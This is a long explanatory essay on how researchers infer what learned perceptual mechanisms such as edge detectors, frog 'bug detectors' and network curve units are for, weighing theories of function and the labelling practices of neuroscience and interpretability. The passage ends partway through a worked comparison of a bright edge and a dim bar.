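# How to tell what a learned perceptual mechanism is for, and when human categories mislead

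## What does it mean to ask what a learned perceptual mechanism is for?

Perception depends on internal mechanisms that turn raw stimulation, such as light on a retina or pixel values from a camera, into something an animal or machine can act on. In brains and artificial neural networks, most of these mechanisms arise through evolution, growth or learning. Nobody writes down what each one is for, so investigators have to work it out afterwards. Neuroscientists record from nerve cells, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the insides of artificial networks. Both groups tend to describe what they find in ordinary terms such as "edge detector", "face cell" and "curve detector". Philosophers have long argued over what justifies these terms.

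The habit goes back at least to the 1950s, when the physiologist Horace Barlow moved small targets by hand in front of a frog's eye while recording from single cells in its retina. One type of cell fired most vigorously when a black disc moved rapidly back and forth, and intact frogs turned towards the same disc and snapped at it. Barlow called the cells bug detectors. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a founding book on computational vision, Marr (1982) quotes Barlow's account at length and recalls the excitement it caused, but then complains that such recordings describe how cells behave without explaining it.

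### How mechanisms arise without a designer

Brains and artificial networks have a roughly similar structure. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, trace research on artificial networks to the observation that human intelligence emerges from many simple neurons, working in parallel, that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. A unit is one nerve cell in a brain or one artificial neuron in a network. An artificial unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, and in many networks outputs zero if the total is negative.

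Units are arranged in layers. In a vision network, the first layer takes in pixel values, and each later layer takes in the outputs of the one before it. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* follows this progression in an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Within five layers, the network goes from raw pixels to detecting boundaries, curves, eyes and, crudely, very small heads.

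An engineer training a neural network chooses a task and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing the task. For an image classifier, the loss is high when the network assigns a low probability to the correct category. The training procedure feeds in some images, computes the loss, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower it, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with more images. The engineer never decides what a particular unit in the middle of the network should do. InceptionV1, for example, was trained only to classify photographs into categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog, but *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) reports units in it that respond to curved lines at particular orientations.

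Natural selection shaped the genes that guide brain growth, and experience continues to shape the brain, but no one designed it or has written down a loss function for it. Barlow reported in 1972, in a passage that Marr quotes, that early visual experience can permanently change which patterns a cell responds to.

A unit's receptive field is the region and pattern of input that changes its activity. For a cell in the visual cortex, this might be a bright bar at a certain tilt in a small patch of the visual field. A feature is a property of the input, such as the bar's tilt, that some part of the system's internal activity tracks. That activity may be spread over several units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses "feature" for the internal signal itself. It describes one unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and a signal for cars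 that the network spreads over several units, most of which seem to respond mainly to dogs.

Researchers use human terms to describe even the first layer of a learned network. In a review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) stress that no human engineer designs the layers of features, and in the same passage they explain that the first layer typically represents edges.

### One filter, three names

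Two weights are enough to show the difficulty. Take a unit that subtracts the brightness of the left pixel from the brightness of the right one, so that its weights are −1 and +1, and let it output negative numbers. Apply it at every position along a row (engineers call a unit used this way a filter). If the six pixels have the brightness values

10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50

then the filter produces the five differences

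0, 0, 40, 0, 0.

Most people would call this an edge detector, because it outputs 0 where the row is uniform and 40 at the one place where dark meets light. "Contrast meter" fits just as well, since 40 is the size of the brightness difference, and an edge detector would only need to signal whether an edge is present.

A less obvious name is "first step in estimating shading". On a smooth surface of one colour under steady light, brightness depends on the surface's angle to the light, so how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel carries information about how the surface curves. Marr recounts that Berthold Horn had worked out in 1975 how to recover a surface's shape from its shading, given the illumination and the reflectance. A system built to do this might well start by taking differences between neighbouring pixels, and on this row it would get 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. Lehky and Sejnowski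 (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to determine the curvature of simple surfaces from their images, and its units developed receptive fields surprisingly like those of the cortical cells commonly taken to be edge or bar detectors.

Other inputs begin to pull the names apart.

| Row of pixels | Output | Which name it troubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | "Edge detector": there is a steady response and no edge. |
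| 110, 110, 110, 150, 150, 150 | 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 | "Contrast meter", if contrast means a ratio: the bright side is now about 1.4 times the dark side, where before it was 5 times, and the output is the same. |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 (a grey box against an equally grey wall) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | "Edge detector", if the edges meant are those of objects: the box ends somewhere in the row and the filter gives nothing. |

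The original row is also a problem for the shading reading, because a stripe of paint on a flat board would produce the same six values with no curvature to estimate.

"Right minus left" is correct for every possible row, but it doesn't tell us what the subtraction is for, because it doesn't explain why a system should contain it or what would go wrong without it. People say "edge detector" because they want that explanation, but there are several kinds of explanation they could want.

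### Four claims in one name

Calling the filter an edge detector may mean that it responds to edges, that it causes the rest of the system to treat something as an edge, that it represents an edge, or that it exists because it detects edges. Evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unresolved.

Responding is the most modest of the four, and even it has parts. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate sensitivity from specificity. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about a feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's own variability that the feature accounts for. If *s* is the feature, *r* the response, *H* the amount of uncertainty in each and *I* the information they have in common, then

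sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*), and specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*).

Suppose the filter is equally likely to receive no step in brightness, a step up of 40, or a step down of 40, and outputs 0, 40 and −40 respectively. The output always shows whether there is a step, so its sensitivity to "step or no step" is 1. But knowing only that there is a step doesn't determine whether the output is 40 or −40, so the specificity is about 0.58. The filter also tracks the direction of the step, which the word "edge" leaves out. Pohl and colleagues also measure invariance, which is whether other properties of the input still affect the output once the feature of interest is fixed. In this example, the direction of the step still does.

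All these measures depend on which features the investigator thought to vary. Pohl and colleagues imagine looking for the brain's response to ripeness using only apples that are green when unripe and red when ripe. A response to colour would then look like a response to ripeness, and the investigator could discover the mistake only by testing a variety that stays green when ripe.

What a unit causes is a separate question from what it responds to, because later stages may not use its response. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that an internal state may carry information that matters to the animal, in a format that later stages could easily read, and still go unused. A part's causal-role function is the contribution it now makes to some capacity of the whole system. To find it, one has to look at the unit's projective field, Lehky and Sejnowski's term for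 the later units it affects and how it affects them. The same filter, with weights −1 and +1, could contribute to several capacities. One later unit might fire whenever the difference exceeds 20, which would help to trace outlines. Another might average the size of the differences over a patch to measure how rough a texture is, and a third might combine the differences into an estimate of curvature.

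Representing is harder to pin down than either. To say that an internal state represents something is to give it a content, such as "an edge here", which can be wrong. Suppose a shadow falls across a flat white wall and produces the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. The filter's output of 40 is correct if its content is "the brightness of the image changes here", but mistaken if its content is "an object ends here". The output doesn't determine which content the filter has. Baker and colleagues make the same point about the cells in the primary visual cortex that textbooks call edge detectors. Going by the information alone, such a cell could equally well represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small element of some visual texture.

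Researchers hesitate to say that a brain area "represents" a stimulus. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 people, mostly psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. They described experiments in which part of the brain reacted to pictures, often of faces, and asked which descriptions of the reaction the participants would accept. Neuroscientists and psychologists readily agreed that the brain "responds to" the stimulus, "processes" it and "carries information" about it. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that it "represents" the stimulus, even though a very large majority said elsewhere in the survey that cognition involves representations. Evidence that the brain area fed into a wider face-recognition network made no detectable difference to their use of the word. When an area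 that responds to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists were on the whole unwilling to say that it had misrepresented anything. Their reluctance is odd, because most philosophers hold that a state that cannot misrepresent is not a representation, and it suggests that "represents" in a laboratory report often means little more than "responds to".

To ask why the mechanism is there is to ask about its history. A part's selected-effect function is the past effect that explains why evolution or learning kept it. Hearts, for example, exist because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (2024) extends the idea to learning with the example of a rat that learned to press a lever because pressing it brought food. It is disputed whether training gives parts of an artificial network functions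 in the same sense. But two filters with identical weights could have different histories. Training might have kept one because it helped find the outlines of objects, and the other because it helped judge the curvature of surfaces.

### Projection, and why a wrong label matters

Researchers often name an artificial unit by collecting the images that excite it most and looking for what they have in common. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that this method relies on the interpreters' prior beliefs, and that people may project their own understanding onto a network whose concepts are unfamiliar. The method also tends to yield a plausible story for arbitrarily chosen combinations of units, so plausibility is weak evidence that an interpretation is right. Projection means reading a human category into a mechanism and then treating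 it as something found there. The category may fit, but it is a mistake to count the fit as a discovery when the investigator supplied the category and never put it to a test it could fail.

The choice of label matters because people use labels to predict what a unit will respond to. Many of the images that most strongly activate one unit studied by Cammarata and colleagues show clocks, and they remark that one might easily take it for a clock detector. Anyone who did would expect it to respond little to a bare arc on a plain background. But simple drawings of curves drove curve units like this one up to 24 standard deviations above their average activity on photographs.

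Calling a curve unit a clock detector would also lead to wrong predictions about what happens when someone changes it. An investigator could test the label by ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what changes (in a brain, this is called a lesion). Olah and colleagues traced the outputs of the curve units into later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, so ablating one could well impair the network on images with no clock in them. An investigator who believed the label would expect the network to get worse at clocks and little else. Sharkey and colleagues treat every description of a part as a hypothesis, to be judged by whether it predicts the part's activity on new inputs and the effects of changing it. They add that their own field has too often mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions.

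Tests of this kind can rule out "clock", but they do less to settle whether "curve" or "edge" is the right kind of word. That leaves two questions. The first is how to infer a mechanism's function when no designer left a plan and the same responses are compatible with several functions. The second is whether words like "edge" and "surface" can explain learned perceptual mechanisms. These words come from humans, whose own perception depends on learned mechanisms, and if the words are partly a product of those mechanisms, they may not be able to explain them.

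## Can training give a mechanism a function?

Anyone who asks what a mechanism is for assumes that it has a function. That assumption is safe for a corkscrew, which somebody made to open bottles, but less safe for a unit in a trained network. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1970s about what would give even a heart a function.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists the usual requirements for a theory of function. The theory should separate functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function. Naming a part's function should, at least sometimes, explain why the part exists. A part should also be able to have a function it cannot perform, as a broken arm does. None of the main theories meets all three requirements for a trained unit without some disputed assumption.

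### Present roles and past effects

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is whatever it contributes to a complex activity of the whole system. An investigator chooses the activity and breaks it down into the activities of the parts, so the two-pixel filter has one function when the investigator is studying how the system traces outlines and another when studying how it judges roughness. These causal-role functions don't depend on how a part arose, so trained units can have them just as evolved ones can.

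Cummins's account has trouble accommodating malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that if a part's function is something it is now disposed to do, it cannot have that function and lack the disposition. On this view, a filter with a corrupted weight has changed its role rather than malfunctioned. Some defenders of Cummins reply that biology can manage without malfunction. Others count a part as abnormal when it differs from what is statistically typical, which is hard to apply to a network that exists in a single copy.

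Larry Wright looked to the past instead, proposing in 1973, roughly, that a thing's function is a consequence of it that helps to explain why it is there. Christopher Boorse's best-known counterexample, which Garson (2012) retells in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, is a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas. The leak persists because it knocks out every scientist who tries to mend it, so on Wright's theory its function is to knock out scientists.

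In the early 1980s, Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently ruled out such cases by requiring that a function come from selection. The leak was not selected over other leaks that were worse at knocking people out. Hearts, however, were selected, because hearts of one structure pumped blood better than hearts of another, and the genes behind them spread. A function acquired this way is called a selected-effect function. This account makes malfunction easy to understand, because a part keeps the function it was selected for even when its present condition prevents it from performing that function.

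Millikan's version depends on copying. In her sense, one thing copies another if it shares certain features with the original because the original had them, so that a different original would have produced a different copy. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff, 2023) gives Millikan's full definition: a part has the function F if some of its ancestors did F, if having their structure was correlated with doing F across a set that included things without that structure, and if this correlation helps to explain why the part exists. Hearts do not copy one another directly, but the genes whose function is to produce hearts do.

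### What is the frog's "bug detector" for?

The frog is the usual test case, although "bug detector" has not always meant the same type of cell. Barlow (1953) called the on-off cells "fly detectors" in *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina*. These cells fire briefly when a small light appears and again when it disappears. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) were tempted to call a different class "bug perceivers", but named them net convexity detectors.

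Lettvin's group placed a frog facing the inside of an aluminium hemisphere and used magnets to move objects across it while recording from fibres of the optic nerve. A convexity fibre fired when a small dark object entered its receptive field, and kept firing if the object stopped there. When they moved a dark square, larger than the field, through it edge first, the fibre did not respond, but it responded well if a corner led the way. It did not respond to a colour photograph of flowers and grass that they waved in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) quotes a 1964 paper in which Barlow and two colleagues largely agree with Lettvin's group but "do not feel happy with the names they give their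 units".

When philosophers ask what the frog's signal represents, they usually mean the state that triggers the tongue, which is further along the visual pathway than the retina. The distinction matters because when Lettvin and colleagues recorded from cells deep in the tectum, the part of the frog's brain where the fibres from the retina end, none of those cells behaved like the fibres that fed them.

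Suppose that ancestral frogs left more offspring because this signal led them to catch flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views of what the signal's content would be. Millikan starts from the system that uses the signal. The prey-catching mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it succeeded when the signal coincided with food, so she concludes that the signal means "frog food". Neander focuses on the system that produces the signal. A frog's eye cannot detect nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had, so she concludes that the content is "small dark moving thing". Manolo Martínez looks for the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, movement and food so often go together, and arrives at something like "fly", which Marc Artiga also favours. Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into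 "small, dark, moving frog food".

The readings disagree about when the frog has made a mistake.

| What sets off the signal | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly passing by | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A dark scrap of meat on a thread | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A small dark disc moved by a magnet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, seen by a frog with a damaged thalamus | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

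Only the last row involves malfunction. When the frog strikes at the disc, its visual system is working properly and doing what the same system did for its ancestors. Millikan can still call the signal false, because on her theory a mechanism that is working properly can produce a false signal whenever the outside conditions it relies on are missing. Neander has to look for error in damaged animals or abnormal conditions.

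Neander also argued that Millikan's method makes the signal's meaning too specific. A strike would not have helped an ancestral frog if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby, so the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replied that the visual system could not have the function of tracking anything so specific, because nothing that reaches the eye carries that information. The reply seems reasonable, but it concedes part of Neander's point, since it accepts that what the eye can detect limits what the signal means.

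Jerry Fodor was more pessimistic. He argued that if every small dark moving thing in a frog's surroundings were a fly, detecting small dark moving things would be exactly as useful as detecting flies, so an appeal to function could not settle which of the two the frog detects. Daniel Dennett and, more recently, Karl Bergman accept that the frog's signal has no fully determinate content. Recording from more cells would not settle the matter, because the cell fires in the same way whichever interpretation is right. Nobody observed the selection either, and Garson concedes that the evolutionary history of many features of the brain is largely speculation.

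### Retention without copying

Natural selection is also too slow to explain some brain functions. Part of the visual system helps people read, but writing is too recent for evolution to have built a region for it. Garson argues that selection also happens within a lifetime and need not involve copying. On his generalized theory, a part's function is the activity that contributed to its being reproduced, or merely retained, over others in its population.

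Garson's main example is the competition between synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the following months most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and this did not change after the cover came off. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept cells that responded to both. Synapses carrying signals from the open eye must have displaced those carrying signals from the covered one. Garson concludes that a surviving synapse has the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, since that activity is why it survived.

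The words "within a population" matter because they exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. According to Garson, this is because scattered rocks don't affect one another's chances of survival, whereas competing synapses do. He applies the same standard to Hebb's rule, by which a connection strengthens when one cell repeatedly activates another. Without competition, he argues, the rule doesn't create any new function.

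Roloff defends Millikan by attacking this idea of a population. Neander had already suggested piling the rocks up, so that the waves grind the soft ones against the hard ones. Garson answered that each member of a real population affects many others, not just its neighbours. But in a pile of three rocks, every rock affects every other. Peter Schulte proposed a stricter test, which requires one member to harm another's prospects by behaving in a way that improves its own. Roloff argues that this test is too broad, because predators and prey pass it, and so do a synapse in one animal and a synapse in a rival animal. When the set of competitors is that large, "it survived because it did this better than the others" is no longer a useful explanation.

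Roloff also objects that copying can explain why a trait is common, while retention can only explain why one individual has lasted. All of the individual's traits last with it, so it is hard to say which one selection favoured. Roloff would rather give the synapse what Millikan calls a derived function. The brain has an evolved mechanism for strengthening connections that lead to successful behaviour, and each connection it strengthens inherits a function from that mechanism. Garson finds this account needlessly roundabout.

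Either route could give the kitten's synapse much the same function, so the choice between them matters little there. It matters a great deal for an artificial network, because Millikan's route starts from a mechanism that evolved, and people invented the procedure that trains a network.

### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight *w* by

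Δ*w* = −*η* ∂*L*/∂*w*.

Here *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* alone increases, and the learning rate *η* is a small positive number that sets the step size.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is close enough to natural selection to give a network's parts functions. Weight configurations that reduce error tend to stay, much as traits that raise fitness do. They note an important difference, that mutations are random and weight changes are not, but think it doesn't matter because both processes have a clear goal. They are probably right that randomness doesn't matter. A breeder who could choose mutations would still be selecting if the animals with those mutations then outbred the others. But a single training run contains only one network, and each update overwrites its previous weights, so there are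 no other networks for it to outcompete.

Gradient descent can strengthen a connection because of its effect without selecting among actual variants. Suppose that a connection of weight *w* carries a filter's output *f* to a unit whose own output is *p* = *wf*, and that the correct output is *t*. If the loss is *L* = ½(*p* − *t*)², then ∂*L*/∂*w* = (*p* − *t*)*f*. Let *f* = 2, *t* = 1, *w* = 0.1 and the learning rate *η* = 0.1. The unit outputs 0.2, the derivative is −1.6, and the weight rises by 0.16 to 0.26. The loss falls from 0.32 to about 0.12. The weight rose because raising it would reduce the loss. This resembles selection for an effect, but the only alternatives were slightly different values of *w* that enter the calculation and that no actual network had.

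If the same weight starts at 0, the connection has no effect on the output, but the derivative is −2 and the weight still rises by 0.2. So the rule can strengthen a connection for an effect it has never had, whereas Wright, Millikan and Garson all trace functions to something a part or its predecessors did.

Retention is also a problem, because the bare rule does not retain weights differentially. A weight that has reached its best value stays there because its derivative is zero. A weight that never affected the loss also has a derivative of zero, so it stays at its random initial value.

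Many engineers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The useless weight then fades away, while the useful one persists because the updates that reduce the loss keep restoring it. This looks much more like differential retention. Connections also compete to some extent, even without weight decay. Suppose two connections with inputs of 2 and 1 feed the same unit, whose target is again 1. Trained alone without decay, the weaker connection would grow to a weight of 1. If both start at 0 and train together, it reaches only 0.2 and the stronger one reaches 0.4, because the stronger one removes most of the error that would have strengthened the weaker one.

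On Garson's definition, there is a fair case that training can give functions to connections, provided the competition is between connections within one network and not between networks. Roloff's worry about boundaries is also less serious here than in a brain, since the competitors are the weights that share a loss. The rule calculates a separate derivative for each weight, which partly shows what the training favoured. But the derivative doesn't distinguish between a single weight's effects. If a connection lowered the loss by marking both the outlines of dogs and the texture of their fur, the derivative adds the two effects together.

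Millikan's stricter definition requires copies and rivals, which can exist outside the training run. An engineer might train twenty networks from different random starting weights, keep the most accurate and copy it thousands of times. The copies meet her definition of reproduction. But a particular unit has a direct function only if networks containing such a unit did better because of it. To check that, someone would have to examine the nineteen discarded networks.

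Other philosophers don't require a population. On Nicholas Shea's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places in Millikan's tradition, a system can gain functions when individual learning stabilizes an outcome. Whether gradient descent selects therefore depends on how strictly we define selection. The basic rule provides feedback from consequences but no selection. Weight decay and shared error bring it closer to what happens in the kitten's cortex, but only choosing among whole networks resembles evolution.

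### By-products of training

Even a theory that assigns functions readily should not count everything a trained unit does as a function. Suppose training shapes the two-pixel filter to help find outlines, and the only unit reading it outputs the filter's value minus 20, or zero if that is negative. A sharp step of 40 makes the later unit output 20. A gentle ramp makes the filter output 10, so the later unit outputs zero and the filter's response to the ramp has no effect on later processing.

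A slight change to the filter's weights would leave the later unit at zero, so the derivative for that ramp is also zero. Ramps therefore played no part in shaping the filter. It responds to them only because it performs the same subtraction on every input, just as a nose that is good for breathing happens to hold up glasses. Someone who measured only the filter's responses would find that it reliably tracks gentle slopes in brightness, and might well conclude that this is its function.

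Some by-products are harmful. The same filter outputs 40 at the edge of a shadow. If the network then mistakes shadows for objects, training on those images adjusts the weights to weaken this response. The response survives despite these adjustments because the benefit of finding real outlines outweighs the harm.

A mechanism's function is harder to identify when two effects helped together, as with Fodor's flies. If every outline in the training images was also a change of colour, the updates don't distinguish between the two. An investigator is still better off than with the frog, because the training images may survive. The investigator can look for cases where one occurs without the other, or train again on images that separate them.

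### Can users supply the function?

A network is an artefact, and artefacts normally get their functions from people's intentions. This explains the function of the network as a whole, because people built InceptionV1 to classify photographs, but it is harder to extend to the parts. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks do not get functions from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

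The abstract proposes deployment functions as a way around this problem. A system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and a component has one if it contributes to that use, whether or not anyone knows how. The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so the abstract concludes that the minerals' function was to form the plates.

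Deployment functions are in effect Cummins's causal roles, except that the user, rather than the analyst, chooses the capacity. The user's purpose sets a standard, so a component that spoils the result can count as malfunctioning. *Doing without etiological functions* also argues that deployment functions suit interpretability research better than functions based on training history, since researchers who want to predict or fix a network's failures care about the task it does now, which may differ from its training task.

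That is a good reason to want the concept, but it doesn't answer the question that led Wright to history. A museum's use of a network cannot explain why training produced a particular filter months earlier. The theory also has trouble with broken parts. If a component has a function because it contributes to some use, then one that has stopped contributing seems to have lost its function, which was also the problem with Cummins's account. The "characteristic" contribution mentioned in the abstract has to mean what the component did before it broke, or what its counterparts do in other copies, so the theory still needs some history or statistics. And since frogs have no users, a theory of this kind gives the frog's eye and the network's filter functions in different senses of the word.

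### Selected for tracking what?

Even if training does select, we still have to say what it selects for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that language models have trouble meeting the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that features learned in pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of text, represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later fine-tuning redirects these features towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and human annotations, rather than towards the world itself.

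The argument also applies to vision. An image classifier lowers its loss by matching the labels in its training set, so if a labeller has marked a husky as a malamute, answering "malamute" lowers the loss. A unit that helps produce that answer might have the function of tracking malamutes, or of tracking what labellers call malamutes. A frog that strikes at a pebble goes hungry no matter what anyone believes about pebbles, so its history has a connection to the world that the classifier's history seems to lack.

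The usual reply is that a network may match the labels by tracking the world, since most labels are right. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point about predicting words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports a related suggestion by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, that some training in effect requires a model to align its outputs with the state of the world and may thereby give it a world-directed function. These replies allow for world-directed functions but don't establish that any particular unit has one. To establish that, an investigator would need cases where the labels are wrong, and would need to know whether the unit tracked the labels or the world in those cases and whether that tracking was what lowered the loss.

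### One filter, several verdicts

We can compare the theories using a final case. A laboratory trains the two-pixel filter to find outlines, in a single run with weight decay. A museum then attaches new units to the filter and uses the system to estimate the depth of carvings from their shading, a task that requires the filter's response to gentle ramps. Later, a fault sets the filter's left weight to zero, so it outputs only the brightness of the right pixel.

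| Theory | What the filter is for at the museum | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role (Cummins) | Supplying slopes in brightness, if depth estimation is the capacity under study | It has lost that role, but is not malfunctioning |
| Selected effect (Millikan) | Nothing directly, since the run had no copies or rivals; perhaps finding outlines, if it can inherit a function from the training procedure | It malfunctions only if it inherited a function |
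| Generalized selected effect (Garson) | Finding outlines, if competing connections form a population | It malfunctions, because it cannot mark outlines |
| Deployment | Supplying slopes in brightness, because the museum uses the system to estimate depth | It malfunctions, because it spoils the estimates |

The filter's response to ramps was a by-product in the laboratory but is its purpose at the museum, even though its weights have not changed. Part of this disagreement disappears once we specify the question. The filter's history in the laboratory explains why it has these weights, while its use at the museum explains why changing them would matter. But Garson and Millikan disagree even though both are answering the question of why the part exists.

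The historical theories also face an objection that the table omits. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect physical replica of himself with no past, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats the case as one of the most influential challenges to tying representation to history. A similar case can be made with the filter. If a random number generator happened to produce the weights −1 and +1, and nobody had yet trained or used the result, Millikan and Garson would have to say that it had no function, even though it would respond to every row of pixels exactly as the trained filter does.

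## Does what a unit responds to show what it is for?

A random filter and a trained one can respond identically, so a unit's history cannot be determined from its responses alone. Responses are still the easiest thing to measure, and most familiar names for visual cells come from them. How much a unit's responses reveal about its present role depends partly on which stimuli the investigator tried.

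### How a stimulus gave its name to a cell

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They wanted to extend the work of Stephen Kuffler, who had found that cells in the retina have round receptive fields, in which light at the centre has the opposite effect to light in the surrounding ring. So they tried small spots of light, and a black dot glued to a piece of glass. For about a month the cortical cells hardly responded. Hubel (1981) recalls in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that one cell then began firing rapidly as they slid the glass into the apparatus. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line was within a narrow range of orientations.

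Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, describe recordings from 40 anaesthetised cats, which they also paralysed to keep the eyes still. They shone patterns of light on a screen 1.5 metres from the cat while an electrode picked up a cell's firing, and mapped where light excited the cell and where it inhibited it. They classified 233 of their 303 cells as "simple". In these cells the excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side, with straight, parallel boundaries, and light that covered both regions had little or no effect. They could usually predict from the map roughly how a simple cell would respond to a new shape. The other 70 cells were "complex", and maps made with small spots did not predict their responses. A typical complex cell responds to a line at the right tilt almost anywhere in its receptive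 field.

In this paper, an "edge" is a stimulus in which two areas of different brightness meet along a straight line. It was the best stationary stimulus for only 17 of the 233 simple cells, those with one excitatory region next to one inhibitory region. Another 78 had a narrow central strip and responded best to a slit of light, and 21 responded best to two parallel slits. Hubel and Wiesel studied the remaining 117 mainly with moving patterns and did not assign them to a type.

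Mostly other people inferred the cells' function from the stimulus. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, recall that after 1962 researchers generally assumed that these cells served to detect the boundaries of objects. Hubel was more careful in his Nobel lecture, where he described simple and complex cells as specific for the direction of a short line segment, and "best not thought of as 'line detectors'", because they are no more line detectors than curve detectors. When someone looks at a white egg on a dark background, a cell responds if the egg's outline crosses its receptive field at about the right tilt, while cells whose fields fall wholly inside the egg are unaffected. Perceiving the outline would presumably take a whole set of such cells, and Hubel said it was a complete mystery how later stages combined their signals.

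### Bars or stripes?

A different account of the same cells grew out of experiments by Campbell and Robson in 1968. *Theory of Edge Detection* (Marr and Hildreth, 1980) says those experiments showed that the visual system processes an image through several independent channels in parallel, each tuned to an orientation and a spatial frequency (the number of light and dark stripes in a given distance). In its extreme form, the account is that the visual cortex is a Fourier analyser. Experimenters like striped patterns because of Fourier's theorem. As *Sex & vision I* explains, any image can be made by adding together smoothly varying stripes with suitable frequencies, strengths and positions.

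Six weights are enough to show how one unit can fit both accounts. Let a unit multiply six neighbouring pixels by

−1, −1, +2, +2, −1, −1

and add up the results. A bright bar two pixels wide, 10, 10, 50, 50, 10, 10, gives −20 + 200 − 20 = 160. An evenly lit row gives 0. On these tests the unit looks like a bar detector. Now try it on rows of stripes with brightness values of 10 and 50, sliding each pattern along to find the largest output. Stripes one pixel wide give 0, stripes two pixels wide give 160, stripes three pixels wide give 120, and anything wider gives 80. So the unit is also a filter that prefers stripes two pixels wide. The lone bar and the best stripes produce exactly the same output, because the unit receives only six pixels and the two patterns are identical there.

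That tie is also a reason to doubt the extreme form of the Fourier account. *Visual crowding illustrates the inadequacy of local vs. global* points out that Fourier analysis is global, because the weight it gives to each frequency depends on the brightness pattern across the entire image, whereas a cortical cell receives input from a small patch. Marr and Hildreth make the same point and add three others. Each channel has a bandwidth of about 1.6 octaves, roughly a threefold range of frequencies, which is coarse for a frequency analyser. Early vision is not linear, meaning that the response to two patterns together is not always the sum of the responses to each. And the channels seem to encode only rudimentary information about phase, the position of the stripes, which is needed to rebuild the image.

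These objections count against the theory that the cortex as a whole carries out a Fourier analysis, but they don't show that "bar" is a better name than "stripe filter" for a particular cell. If a unit is linear, its weights determine its response to every image. Measuring the weights with bars therefore leads to the same predictions as measuring them with stripes, and no further recording from that unit can favour either name.

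*Spatial frequency channels depend on stimulus bandwidth in normal and amblyopic vision* reanalysed several datasets on how well people detect faint patterns. In people with normal vision, the channels appeared to respond best to higher spatial frequencies when the test pattern was a striped patch than when it was visual noise. A channel's measured preferred frequency therefore depends partly on the stimulus used to measure it.

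### The bright edge and the dim bar

Marr and Hildreth also object to the feature-detector account. They argue that if a simple cell is linear, it will respond to many things besides bars, and more strongly to a bright edge than to a dim bar. Its output is therefore not specific enough to show that a bar is present.

The six-weight unit shows how badly this can go. Give it a dim bar, only 4 units brighter than its background:

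10, 10, 14, 14, 10, 10, which gives −20 + 56 − 20 = 16.

Then give it a bright edge:

10, 10, 90, 90, 90, 90, which gives −20 + 360 − 180 = 160.

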